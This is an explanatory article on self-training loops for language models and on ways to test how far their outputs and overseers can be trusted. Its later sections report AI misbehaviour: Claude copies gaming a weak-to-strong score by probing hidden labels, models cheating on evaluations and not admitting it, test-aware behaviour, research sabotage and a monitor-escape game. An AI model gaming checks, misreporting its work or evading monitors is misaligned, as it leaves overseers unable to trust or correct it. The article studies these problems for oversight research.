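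These results seem to conflict with DeepMind's, where a critic that wasn't trained was no better than having no critic. One likely explanation is the amount of optimisation. The generator has much less chance to learn a fixed critic's weaknesses when the best of 20 solutions is picked than it does over a long training run. Best-of-n selection also treats each question separately, so it can't produce a habit that works on every question, such as writing in the judge's voice. With only 28 questions, Arcadia's test could have missed a small benefit. Its critics also had no private reasoning, and they sometimes raised several false objections before finding a real error, by which time the judge had reason to distrust them.

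A builder could still use Arcadia's method to reject a bad protocol before paying for training. If accuracy already falls when the judge picks the best of ten answers, training on that judge's verdicts will probably lower it too. A protocol that passes this test may still fail in training, because some of the generator's tricks appear only after long training.

### Prompts without a final answer

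Google DeepMind's study covers only mathematics, and the other two experiments also used tasks that a program could check. The researchers could therefore see when the judge was failing, but the results don't show whether a critic helps with prompts that depend on taste or values. In mathematics, a judge can catch a false objection by repeating the calculation. If a critic called the curator's exhibition dull, no calculation could show that the critic was wrong, so bluffing might work even better.

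The DeepMind team suggests testing such prompts by training smaller models and treating the verdicts of a stronger judge, kept out of training, as correct. This would reveal tricks that work only on the weaker judge, but it would miss errors that both judges share. The wrong answers in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* also fooled larger models not used in the training.

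## Letting the models write the prompts as well

Training also needs prompts, which so far have come from outside the system. Once a generator does well on a fixed set of prompts, it can learn little more from them, and somebody has to find harder ones. A third model, the challenger, can write new prompts instead.

Letting the models write the prompts removes one of the last regular human contributions, but it adds a source of error. A prompt that nobody has read may be trivial, impossible to answer or nearly identical to the previous one, and the judge still has to grade the answers.

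### A model that grades its own practice

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, started with Meta's Llama 2 70B, 3,200 human-written examples of prompts and answers, and 1,630 examples of how to score an answer out of five. After training on these, the model went through two rounds of the following procedure:

1. A separate chat model, which never changes, reads eight example prompts and writes a new one. People wrote six of the eight.
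2. The model in training writes four answers.
3. The same model scores each answer three times and takes the average.
4. The answers with the highest and lowest scores become a preference pair.
5. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a training method that works directly on such pairs, makes the preferred answers more probable relative to the rejected ones.

The model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.9% to 15.4% and then 20.4%. It also became a slightly better judge, agreeing with human rankings 81.7% of the time, up from 78.7%. Most of its improvement as a judge came earlier, from the scoring examples, which the researchers had selected using human rankings. Those examples raised agreement from 65.1% to 78.7%.

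GPT-4 picked the winning answers, and the average answer more than doubled in length, so judges' usual preference for long answers may explain part of the gain. Performance on mathematics and logic hardly improved. Yuan and colleagues expect the gains to level off in practice.

### Prompts that a program or a vote can grade

Absolute Zero, a method from 2025, needs no human-written training prompts. Its challenger writes small programming puzzles in which the generator has to work out a program's output, the input that produced a given output, or the program that turns given inputs into given outputs. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) describes how a code executor runs the program to confirm that the puzzle is valid, and later to check the answer. The grades are therefore reliable, but every prompt has to be about code.

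Reliable grades don't guarantee useful prompts. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) report in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* that Absolute Zero's challenger tended to write trivial puzzles, such as a function that returns its input unchanged.

R-Zero, also from 2025, replaced the executor with a majority vote over the generator's own answers. Its challenger, which writes the prompts, gets the highest reward when about half of the generator's answers agree with the majority. This keeps the prompts from being too easy or too hard, but it also favours prompts whose majority answer is less reliable. Voting also rules out most open-ended prompts.

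R-Zero's gains also fade after a few rounds. *R-Diverse* (2026) attributes this to a "diversity illusion", in which the prompts look varied but keep exercising the same skills, as requests for five lost crowns, six lost swords and seven lost manuscripts might. The usual penalty for repetition also covers only the current batch, so the challenger can repeat old prompts in later rounds. R-Diverse keeps a memory of earlier prompts and compares prompts by the skills they require. Its gains lasted for more rounds than those of earlier methods.

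### Hints in place of grades

*G-Zero* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) removed the judge so that the challenger could write any kind of prompt. The challenger also writes a short hint with each prompt. If the prompt asks for a resignation letter, the hint might be to thank the manager for something specific and offer to help with the handover.

The generator first answers without the hint. The system then measures how much less probable that same answer becomes when the hint is added to the prompt. For an answer of T tokens:

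δ = (1/T) · Σ [log p(token | prompt) − log p(token | prompt and hint)]

Each token's probability also depends on the earlier tokens of the answer. If the average log-probability per token is −0.8 without the hint and −1.1 with it, δ is 0.3, so the hint made a typical token about 26% less probable.

The challenger's reward is δ minus two penalties, one for long hints and one for prompts that resemble others in the batch. A 400-character hint lowers the reward by 0.06, which is a lot given that δ averaged about 0.05 in one model's final training data.

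The generator then writes a second answer from the prompt and the hint. DPO trains it to prefer this answer to the first when given only the prompt, so that it learns to answer as if it had the hint.

A large δ shows only that the hint made the first answer less probable. It doesn't show that the second answer is better, because the formula doesn't include the second answer. An instruction to write in French would produce a large δ, and so would a false statement. Suppose the prompt asks when the Suez Canal opened, and the generator correctly answers 1869. A hint that gives the date as 1879 would make that answer much less probable, so the challenger would earn a high reward and the generator could learn the wrong date.

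Huang and colleagues discard the half of the pairs with the highest δ before training the generator, partly because the hints in those pairs may give the answer away. The challenger therefore gets the most reward for pairs that the generator never trains on. The paper also proves that an idealised version of the method gets close to the best possible generator, but the bound gets worse as more of the preferences are wrong. The proof therefore has to assume that hints usually lead to better answers.

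The measured gains were small. After two rounds, the average over seven measures rose from 34.0 to 35.4 for Qwen3-8B and from 42.8 to 43.9 for Llama-3.1-8B. Four of the seven measures were versions of one instruction-following test. On AlpacaEval, a test of general requests, Llama's win rate rose from 24.1% to 27.9%, but Qwen's fell from 8.9% to 8.5%. More surprisingly, Qwen's score on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition rose from 7.2% to 12.4%, although less than a tenth of its training prompts were about mathematics.

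### One iteration of J-Zero

*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) brought the judge back and trained it along with the other two models. The challenger and the generator start as copies of the same base model, either Qwen3-4B or Qwen3-8B, which has had no training as an assistant. The judge is a separate reward model, with its scores rescaled to between 0 and 1. Each iteration has three stages.

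In the first stage, the challenger learns to write prompts that the generator answers badly. For a correctly formatted prompt,

challenger's reward = max(0, 1 − mean score − repetition penalty)

The penalty grows with the share of the batch that has similar wording. A badly formatted prompt earns −1 minus the penalty.

Suppose the generator writes four answers to a prompt and the judge scores them 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2, for a mean of 0.55. With a repetition penalty of 0.05, the challenger's reward is 1 − 0.55 − 0.05 = 0.40.

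In the second stage, the challenger stops training and writes a larger pool of prompts. The system keeps the prompts whose scores have the largest standard deviation, and the generator trains on them with GRPO. In the example, the standard deviation is 0.27, and training would make the first two answers more likely and the last two less likely.

If all four answers had scored 0.2, the challenger would have received a higher reward, 0.75. But the system would have dropped the prompt, because the standard deviation would have been zero and equal scores give GRPO no training signal. This selection keeps impossible prompts out of the generator's training, even though the challenger is rewarded for writing them. It doesn't filter out prompts where the judge gives similar answers very different scores, because those scores also have a wide spread.

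In the third stage, the judge learns from pairs of answers to prompts held back from the generator's training. If it decided for itself which answer in each pair was better, it could reinforce its own biases. J-Zero instead assumes an order based on how each answer came about:

- In a role pair, the generator and the challenger both answer the prompt, and the generator's answer counts as better. The generator has trained to answer prompts, while the challenger has only trained to write them.
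- In a decomposition pair, the challenger splits the prompt into three to five subtasks, the generator answers each one, and the challenger combines the results. The combined answer counts as better than the generator's single attempt.

The second kind of pair is based on iterated amplification. Chu and colleagues include it because the judge would learn nothing from role pairs alone about answers better than the generator's current ones. The judge then trains on both kinds of pair like an ordinary reward model.

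For the curator's prompt, the subtasks might be to choose five cultures and periods, find an artefact from each, explain its significance and describe its mystery. The combined list would probably be more thorough, but nothing in the process checks whether the artefacts exist. Role pairs could make this problem worse. If the judge rewards invented artefacts, the generator will learn to invent them and the challenger won't. The role pairs will then train the judge to reward them even more.

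### Ten iterations instead of two

J-Zero's scores improved through all ten iterations that Chu and colleagues report, while R-Zero and G-Zero peaked at the second. The table gives the 4B model's average scores at each method's best iteration.

| Method | Tasks with checkable answers | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 44.9 | 9.6 |
| G-Zero | 47.4 | 10.9 |
| R-Zero | 49.6 | 12.7 |
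| J-Zero with a frozen judge | 52.7 | 16.4 |
| J-Zero | 54.4 | 20.8 |

About two thirds of the open-ended gain came from AlpacaEval, where the length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 6.2% to 28.6%. The 8B model's win rate rose from 12.9% to 33.5%. Gains were smaller on harder tests. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, the 4B model's win rate rose from 0.9% to 2.2%.

The version with a frozen judge kept up with the full version for three iterations and then levelled off, which suggests that later iterations depend on training the judge. It still achieved 60% of the full gain on open-ended tasks and 82% on checkable ones. A builder could get most of the benefit from self-written prompts and a good existing reward model, without the more complicated third stage.

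The starting model may matter even more. The Qwen models had not been trained as assistants, so part of their gain may be the improvement that any such training brings. When Chu and colleagues started from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which had already been trained as an assistant, the open-ended average rose only from 17.0 to 17.3 and the checkable average from 44.1 to 46.0. That model is also smaller and comes from a different family, so the cause of the smaller gains is uncertain. But someone hoping to improve a finished chat model shouldn't expect gains as large as those in the table.

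Rankings of rival methods are also less reliable than they look, because results differ between papers. Huang and colleagues found that R-Zero lowered Qwen3-8B's score on a strict instruction-following measure from 43.1% to 37.6%, while Chu and colleagues found that it raised the same score from 46.4% to 50.5%. G-Zero beats R-Zero on average in the G-Zero paper but loses to it in the J-Zero paper. The comparison with the frozen judge is stronger evidence because it changes only one part of the method.

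### Were the assumed preferences right?

Chu and colleagues tested their assumption by having an outside model, Claude Opus 4.8, pick the better answer in every pair the judge trained on. They showed it each pair in both orders and left out ties.

Opus agreed with 87.9% of the role pairs in the first iteration. Agreement later fell to about 66%, probably because the prompts had become hard for both models. For the decomposition pairs, agreement started at only 21.1%, first passed half in the fourth iteration and later reached 70–80%.

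The bad start probably happened because the generator couldn't yet solve the subtasks reliably, so splitting the prompt gave it more chances to make mistakes. The judge trained on equal numbers of the two kinds of pair, so in the first iteration only about 55% of its labels matched Opus's choice, little better than chance.

As Chu and colleagues point out, one kind of pair was reliable at every stage, but it took a test with an outside model to identify which. A builder could use a small test of this kind to keep decomposition pairs out of training until the combined answers are better.

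The judge improved despite the bad labels. Its accuracy on RM-Bench, a test for reward models, rose from 92.6% to 94.0%. The gain was largest on the hardest pairs, where the better answer has a plainer style than the worse one: accuracy rose from 85.1% to 89.9%. If the judge had only learned to favor whatever the generator produced, style would probably have misled it more often.

Training the judge can also backfire. *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies systems in which one model generates answers, judges them, and trains on its own verdicts. In one experiment, Llama-3.1-8B answered safety prompts, and its verdicts on its own answers initially matched GPT-5's 84.8% of the time. At that level, three rounds of training improved the answers. The researchers then corrupted some of the correct verdicts, which lowered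 the match rate to 72.1%.

The corrupted verdicts made the answers worse. After an identical first round, answer quality fell by another 12.8 points when the model continued to judge itself, but by only 0.1 points when a frozen copy did the judging. The changing judge had amplified the effect of a modest number of errors. J-Zero probably avoided this because its judge is a separate model that doesn't learn from its own verdicts. The threshold also depends on the model and the task, so 84.8% isn't a safe level for every system.

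Some ways of making pairs with a known order are safer. *Verifier-Harness Co-Evolution for Training-Free Self-Improvement on Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) uses pairs of answers that differ in one declared property, where the better answer is known. The method improves a judging program without training any model, and it adopts a new version of the program only if that version beats the current one on these pairs. With Qwen3-8B, the method's answers won 59% of comparisons with the model's direct answers, averaged over six open-ended tests. The lists for auditing the curator's critic would also work, because the catalogued original is certainly more truthful than the copy with an invented artefact, whereas a list assembled from subtasks might be no better than a single attempt.

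### What still comes from outside

The "from Zero data" in J-Zero's full name means that the loop uses no outside prompts or answers. Like the earlier methods, it still depends on things that people supplied.

| Method | Who writes the prompts | What decides which answer is better | Main outside help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rewarding models | A fixed chat model | The generator's own scores | Human examples of prompts, answers and rankings |
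| Absolute Zero | The challenger | Running code | The code executor |
| R-Zero | The challenger | A majority vote | Instructions for the challenger |
| G-Zero | The challenger | The assumption that hints help | Instructions and example hints |
| J-Zero | The challenger | A judge that keeps training | A finished reward model |

J-Zero's judge starts as Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model trained on preference data that people and AI curated together, so the system starts with a good deal of human judgement about what makes an answer better. If that reward model is weak on some subject, ten iterations of self-written prompts may not reveal the weakness.

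People also decide roughly what the challenger writes about. Its instructions list kinds of request, such as emails, travel advice and small programs, include two complete examples, and limit mathematics and logic problems to about one in six requests. A builder who needs answers about museum artefacts would have to change this list, because the challenger's reward does not favour prompts that users send.

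Chu and colleagues stopped each run when the average test score on either group of tasks began to fall, and kept the version from just before the decline. A builder would need similar tests, some with answer keys, to decide when to stop.

Models also graded the open-ended tests. The AlpacaEval grader belonged to the Qwen family, like the generator, and may have favoured writing similar to its own. This is unlikely to explain the whole gain, since the score also rose, from 20.8 to 30.4, on a separate creative-writing test graded by a Gemma model. But the reported results include no comparison by human readers.

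Yang and colleagues recommend separately measuring the generator's ability, the accuracy of its feedback and the quality of its practice tasks. Task quality is a particular concern in J-Zero because its repetition penalty compares only the wording of prompts within a batch, so it could miss both problems that *R-Diverse* describes.

### Why later rounds add less

Either the prompts or the grades can cause a plateau, so Qi and colleagues kept the prompts fixed to isolate the effect of the grades. They used logic puzzles with exactly one solution, about people who either always tell the truth or always lie. A model wrote solutions, judged them and revised the ones it thought were wrong. When it judged a revision to be correct, the original and the revision became a preference pair. The table compares one round of training on these pairs with one round of training on correct labels.

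| Model | Accuracy before | Own verdicts | Correct labels | Performance gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 7.8% | 7.8% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 31.0% | 42.2% | 46.6% | 72% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.5% | 52.8% | 53.6% | 87% |

Larger models needed the labels less, at least on these puzzles. Each further round of training helped less. With a simpler method that had no revision step, the 4B model's score rose from 31.0% to 40.7% in the first round, 43.3% in the second and 44.1% in the third. Moving from easy to harder puzzles raised it to 44.8%, but two rounds with correct labels raised it to 53.3%.

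The order of the labels mattered. The model also reached 53.3% when it trained first on its own verdicts and then on correct labels for harder puzzles, but only 48.0% in the reverse order. This result comes from one model on one kind of puzzle, but it suggests that a builder with only a few correct labels should save them for the final round.

Training the model on its own verdicts mainly made it more consistent at solving problems it could already solve sometimes. The chance that a single attempt was right rose, but the chance that at least one of 32 attempts was right hardly changed. When the researchers used a broader set of prompts, including proofs and science questions, the 4B model's score on a standard mathematics test rose only from 75.8% to 77.4%. They suspect the gain was small because the model couldn't reliably recognise flawed solutions to these prompts, but they couldn't separate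 this from the effect of changing the prompts.

Liu and colleagues offer a more general explanation of plateaus, in a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. They argue that a loop keeps improving only if each round's data contains more structure that the model can learn. To estimate the amount, they train a model on the data and add up how much easier each token becomes to predict:

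learnable information ≈ Σ [log₂(1 / p at first sight) − log₂(1 / p after training)]

A token contributes one bit if its probability rises from 25% to 50%. A trivial puzzle contributes almost nothing because the model predicts it well from the start. Random digits also contribute almost nothing, because training doesn't help the model predict new ones. The most useful prompts are those the model doesn't yet predict well but can learn to.

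In a small experiment modelled on Absolute Zero, this quantity fluctuated widely over the rounds without steadily increasing. Puzzles that asked for a program contained much more of it than the other two kinds. Liu and colleagues propose three remedies:

- Improve the challenger and the judge along with the generator, so that the prompts and feedback keep pace.
- Give the generator more capacity over time, through a larger model or longer reasoning.
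- Let the challenger look for new outside material, such as documents related to the generator's recent failures.

They did not build a system with all three remedies, and they acknowledge that the measure is new and that learnable information isn't always useful. Learnable information can also be false, because a model can learn a consistent set of false dates as easily as a correct one. The third remedy is the most relevant to the curator. A closed loop can rearrange what the models already know about ancient objects, but it can't reveal that a particular object is missing from every museum catalogue. A challenger that reads the catalogues could at least write prompts about real objects.

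### Habits that grow from round to round

Repeated training could also strengthen an unwanted habit, such as flattery. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* by giving models one of seven traits, including flattery, superstitious optimism and contempt for people, then training each new model on text from the one before. An idempotent operation has no further effect when repeated.

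The title is accurate for ordinary fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate the text. Each new model started from the original weights, and the trait usually stayed constant or faded. In one set of 270 runs on free-form documents, it grew substantially in only 12. Growth could also depend on small changes in the training data. In one case, superstitious optimism grew when the first model had trained on 24 examples, but almost disappeared with 26.

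With DPO, however, traits grew reliably, sometimes to an extreme, when each round continued from the previous round's weights and used the newest model's answers as preferred and the original model's as rejected. The growth mostly disappeared when every round started from the original weights. Self-rewarding training uses DPO and continues from the previous weights, so it resembles the riskier setup.

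The resemblance is only partial, because the newest model's answer always won in this experiment, while a real judge might reject or reward flattery. A drop in quality won't necessarily accompany the change either. In most of the DPO runs where optimism grew, a model judge still rated the answers as coherent.

A builder can reduce the risk by restarting each round from the original weights and training on the newest data, though this may lose some of the improvement. The builder can also give the model the same few hundred prompts after every round and compare its answers with the original model's. People should choose those prompts and keep them out of the training loop, because a challenger that drifts with the generator may stop writing prompts that expose the habit.

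## Testing the system on known answers and deciding how far to trust it

Prompts kept out of the training loop can also show whether the finished system answers correctly, as long as somebody knows the correct answers. Since the system is meant to handle questions nobody can check, a builder has to test it on questions people can check and assume that the results carry over to the rest. Four kinds of test are available, and each requires a different assumption.

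### Sandwiching

Ajeya Cotra proposed sandwiching in 2021, and Bowman and colleagues turned it into an experimental design. The researcher picks a task where the model is better than the people using it but worse than experts. The non-experts set up the system however they like, but without help from experts or their writings. Once the non-experts are satisfied, experts grade the results. In Cotra's example, people with no medical training try to get reliable medical advice out of a language model, and clinicians then grade the advice.

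For the curator's system, a builder who knows no archaeology would write the rubric, choose the judge and the critic, and decide when the lists were good enough. A specialist would review the lists only after that. This tests the builder's decision to stop as well as the models, which is valuable because in real use the builder also has to decide when to stop without an answer key.

Bowman and colleagues' experiment with an unreliable chat assistant was a simplified version of this, with answer keys in place of experts.

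| | Exam questions | Timed reading questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Assistant alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the assistant | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (earlier estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People with the assistant still scored about 15 points below experts. They were also overconfident. When the participants' combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right on 81% of the exam questions and 88% of the reading questions. They were overconfident even though they saw the correct answer after each question, which helped them learn what worked but isn't possible when nobody knows the answer.

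Sandwiching tests whether a procedure works while experts still outperform the model. Trusting the procedure after the model surpasses them means assuming that it will keep working when no expert can grade the model.

### Weak-to-strong training

The performance gap recovered and the use of weak-to-strong training as a test both come from experiments by Burns and colleagues in 2023. A small model is trained on correct labels and then labels examples for a strong model, which learns from those labels, including the wrong ones. The small model stands in for a human supervisor, or for a judge that is weaker than the generator.

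The strong model usually recovered about half of the gap on language tasks, but only about 10% on predicting which chat answers people prefer. On chess puzzles, the smallest teachers were almost useless, and going through models of intermediate size helped. When the teacher was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy on chat preferences often rose and then fell as it began to copy the teacher's mistakes. Stopping training at the best moment would have recovered about 5 more percentage points of the gap, but finding that moment required the answer key.

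Burns and colleagues give two reasons why the test may be too easy. Today's strong models may not be good at imitating a small model's errors, but a superhuman model will probably be able to predict human thinking well enough to learn what people would say instead of what is true. Knowledge beyond human level may also be harder to bring out, because it may not appear in the models' pretraining text.

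The test also assumes that the teacher is labelling familiar material. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) tested unfamiliar material, using corrupted images, and found that the student ended up worse than its weak teacher in 11 of 19 kinds of corruption. A judge that works well on requests about Roman pottery might therefore do harm on requests about Andean textiles.

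### Nine copies of Claude on the same problem

Weak-to-strong training produces a single score, so a model can try to raise that score without supervision. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes such an attempt. The weak teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, the strong student was Qwen3-4B-Base, and the main task was to predict which chat answers people prefer. Two human researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and recovered 23% of the performance gap.

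Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, or 800 hours in total, which cost about $18,000. They could run experiments, share findings and send predictions to a server that returned a score. They reached a score of 0.97, which almost closes the gap.

The comparison somewhat favors Claude, because the people tuned existing methods while Claude could invent new ones and ask for a score as often as it liked. Wen, Qiu and colleagues acknowledge in the technical write-up, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, that unlimited scoring made the test set more like a practice set. Results on other datasets are better evidence. Claude's best method scored 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking code, where the human baseline was about half as high. Its second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on code. When Anthropic tried one of the top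 methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, the gain was half a point, within the noise.

Claude also gamed the task in several ways:

- On mathematics, one copy noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually right. It ignored the weak teacher and told the student to pick that answer.
- On code, where the task was to predict whether a program was correct, copies ran the programs against tests and read off the result.
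- Some copies trained with many random seeds and kept the luckiest model.
- Some worked out hidden test labels by changing one prediction and watching the score. If the score rose, the new prediction was right.

The researchers caught and disqualified these entries, but they had not predicted any of the tricks. Limiting submissions stopped the gaming only when the limit was very strict, such as ten submissions over hundreds of hours. Testing on harder examples from the same subject didn't expose the shortcuts, because they worked there too.

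Repeatedly testing a system on the same questions can expose the hidden labels. With 1,000 test questions, changing one answer can move the accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, so detailed scores can reveal the answer key one question at a time. The builder should keep a second set of questions that nobody scores until the end.

### Planted errors

A builder can plant known errors in answers and count how many the system catches. The catch rate also helps estimate how many genuine errors the answers contain. Suppose a builder plants 50 errors in a set of museum labels, and the system finds 40 of them along with 12 genuine ones. If it catches genuine errors at the same 80% rate, the labels had about 15, and about 3 remain.

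This assumes that the generator's own errors are as easy to find as planted ones. They are probably harder to find, so more than 3 are likely left.

One way to get harder errors is to have a capable model hide them. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) describes a game called Backdoor Code, in which one model, the attacker, inserted a hidden fault into a working program. The program still had to pass its original tests, but it also had to give a wrong result on an input the attacker chose. A second model, the inspector, then checked the code, with no comments included, for anything suspicious. More capable attackers succeeded more often, but only because more of their faults worked. Their working faults were no more likely to get past the inspector. The faults were often obvious to people, so the game may not show what happens with well-hidden ones.

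A company can run the same kind of test on its own oversight. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) describes a proposal by Chan and colleagues called oversight red-teaming, in which the company instructs a model to sabotage research and checks whether its usual monitoring catches the sabotage. This is more realistic than a planted typing error, but a model told to sabotage research may choose different methods from one acting on its own.

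### Hard questions with hidden answers

The most direct test is to give the system hard questions whose answers the builder knows but the models can't have seen. These answers can come from unpublished results, private records or events after training ended. Epoch AI's comparison with an unseen human training method was a test of this kind. The curator's museum could use objects that its staff have identified but not yet put in a public catalogue.

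Testing the system on questions with known answers measures how often the answers it accepts are right, which is what the builder most wants to know. The result applies to questions without known answers only if they resemble the ones in the test. That is doubtful, because questions nobody has answered are probably harder.

The answers also have to stay hidden from the model being tested. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports on tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, which ran five leading models 475 times each. All five tried to cheat, for instance by looking up answers online or probing the evaluation software. When asked, they described what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time. The institute treats its counts as a lower bound because its monitor could miss cases.

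Newer models may game the checks less often. In a later benchmark by the company Gray Swan, GPT-6.2 Astra did so at a rate of 0.8%, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 at 4.1%, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Models from several other companies had rates above 10%. A builder should still cut off internet access during the test and keep the answer key on a separate machine.

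### When the generator outgrows the judge

A good test result may not last, because builders replace generators with stronger ones. Engels and colleagues estimated how much this matters in four games, each between an overseer and an adversary trying to get past it. They used Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a player rated 400 points higher should win about 10 games in 11. Each model had a general rating, based on people's votes between chatbot answers, and separate ratings as an overseer and as an adversary in each game. They fitted lines relating the general ratings to the game ratings and used these to estimate how often oversight would succeed.

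| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success with a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five players find the secret killer among them by talking and voting | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge picks the correct side | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | An inspector spots the hidden fault | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor keeps an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

Debate looks much better than the other games, but a judge that guesses would be right half the time. These estimates already include help from intermediate models. In nested oversight, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which oversees an even stronger one. Engels and colleagues chose the number of steps that gave the best result for each game. Every step has to work, so three steps that each succeed 80% of the time will all succeed only 51% of the time.

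Oversight generally succeeded less often as the gap in ability between overseer and adversary grew. In Debate and Wargames, more capable overseers did better, while more capable adversaries hardly improved. In Backdoor Code, adversaries gained more from greater ability than overseers did. Upgrading the overseer therefore helps more in some tasks than in others.

The exact percentages deserve little weight because they are extrapolated from simple games played by old models that were only pretending to be adversaries. Still, a builder who upgrades the generator has no reason to expect the earlier test results to hold, and should rerun the tests.

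### What an approval rate leaves out

Suppose the tests show that the generator is right 60% of the time, and that the judge accepts 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. If p is the share of answers that are right, and a and b are the rates at which the judge accepts right and wrong ones, then

share of accepted answers that are right = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

Now suppose training teaches the generator to exploit the judge, so that the judge accepts 60% of wrong answers. The generator is no better than before. For 1,000 prompts:

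| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 570 | 570 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 40 | 240 |
| Approval rate | 61% | 81% |
| Accepted answers that are right | 93% | 70% |

A builder who assumed the judge still worked as it did in the original tests would calculate that the generator was now right 84% of the time and that 98% of accepted answers were right.

Harder prompts can lower reliability just as much, even if the generator doesn't exploit the judge. Suppose the judge keeps its original error rates but the generator is right on only 20% of 1,000 new prompts. The judge then accepts 190 right answers and 80 wrong ones. Again only 70% of accepted answers are right, but the approval rate has fallen to 27%. The approval rate can therefore rise or fall while reliability drops to the same level. A builder needs to measure p, a and b for each class of prompt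 after training.

### A model that recognises a test

All four tests can mislead if the model can tell a test from real use, because it may pass the test and then behave differently in use. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time when it recognises a test and 70% of the time otherwise. If it recognises the test, its measured accuracy will be about 95% whether the test has 100 questions or 100,000, so adding questions only makes the builder more confident in the wrong figure.

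Training that rewards passing checks could teach a model to take most care where a check seems likely, even if the model has no secret plan. Exam questions look quite different from a curator's email, so the model could take more care with the exam questions. A model with aims of its own would be worse, because it could save its misbehaviour for the cases where it would matter most.

*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) found that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. Watching the system in use, though a natural safeguard, may therefore become less reliable.

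Nobody has a complete answer to the objection that a model may behave differently in a test than in real use. The available replies are attempts to limit the harm this could cause, or to remove the difference between tests and real use.

### A safety case built on debate

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline one for a model that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. The developer would have to defend four claims:

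1. Training has brought the debaters close to their best possible play.
2. Debaters that play this well make mistakes in only a small share of cases.
3. Continued training during use keeps the error rate from drifting above a set limit.
4. The system can't cause unacceptable harm at that error rate.

The third claim partly addresses the objection. Judging and training through debate continue while the model is in use, so the testing never stops. A model could still avoid trying certain strategies during training so that training doesn't reinforce them, which Buhl and colleagues call exploration hacking. Their argument requires a guarantee against this, which they don't yet know how to provide. It also requires reliable human judgement, or a reliable simulation of it, on the questions at the end of each debate.

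The fourth claim restricts the argument to low-stakes settings. Roughly, the most damage one decision can do, multiplied by the number of decisions before the next retraining, has to be small compared with what is at stake. If the worst answer costs £200 and the system gives 500 answers between retrainings, those answers could do at most £100,000 of damage. To keep the damage low, the sketch has the research model work for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, in a data centre with no outside connection. It sends back something like a research paper, and the developers then reset the data centre. The sketch also leaves out questions that involve value judgements.

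Buhl and colleagues don't think a strong argument of this kind is possible yet. For now, the sketch is mainly useful as a list of what a builder would have to show, and a good test score covers only part of that list.

### A statistical limit on bad outcomes

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, limit what a system does instead of trying to establish what it wants. The system always has a safe default, such as deferring to a person. Several overseers, which can be weaker models, score each possible action and the default. The penalty for an action is the total difference between the two sets of scores:

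Δ(action) = Σ |score of the action − score of the default|

The system then takes the action with the highest value of U − λΔ, where U is the main model's estimate of the action's usefulness, Δ is the action's penalty, and λ sets how cautious the system is. Suppose publishing a list of artefacts has a usefulness of 8 and a penalty of 3, while deferring has a usefulness of 2 and no penalty. With λ at 1, publishing scores 5 and deferring scores 2, so the system publishes. With λ at 2.5, publishing scores 0.5 and deferring still scores 2, so the system defers.

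Experience sets the level of caution. After each action, the system learns whether it caused a violation (a loss of 1) or not (0), and updates λ:

new λ = λ + η(loss − α)

Here α is the violation rate the builder will accept, and η is the size of the adjustment. If α is 5% and η is 0.1, a violation raises λ by 0.095 and a safe action lowers it by 0.005, so 19 safe actions cancel one violation. The paper proves that the long-run violation rate ends up at or below α, even if an adversary chooses the situations, provided enough caution eventually stops the harm. In tests on programming tasks and text-based games, the actual rates were close to the targets. In the programming test, weaker overseers held back a stronger agent that was trying to do damage.

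This answers the objection well where it applies, because the limit depends on what the model does in use, not on how it behaved in an earlier test. But somebody has to find out afterwards whether each action was a violation. Broken code will usually become obvious on its own, but an invented artefact on a museum label might not, and a wrong answer about Franz Ferdinand never will. If a model judge reports the violations, the guarantee covers only those the judge detects. The guarantee also limits only the average, so it allows one catastrophic action among many harmless ones.

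### Auditing the people in charge

Bodkin and colleagues propose testing the people responsible for AI-written work. An independent auditor picks an important piece of research or code, and the people who directed it have to explain it without help from AI. They must thoroughly understand the design and how it was carried out, and know the findings well. They don't have to explain what happens inside a neural network beyond what the field understands. If they fail, they have to stop work on that piece, and on any release that depends on it, until they fix the problem. Repeated failures have wider consequences, such as suspending the unit's permission to release anything.

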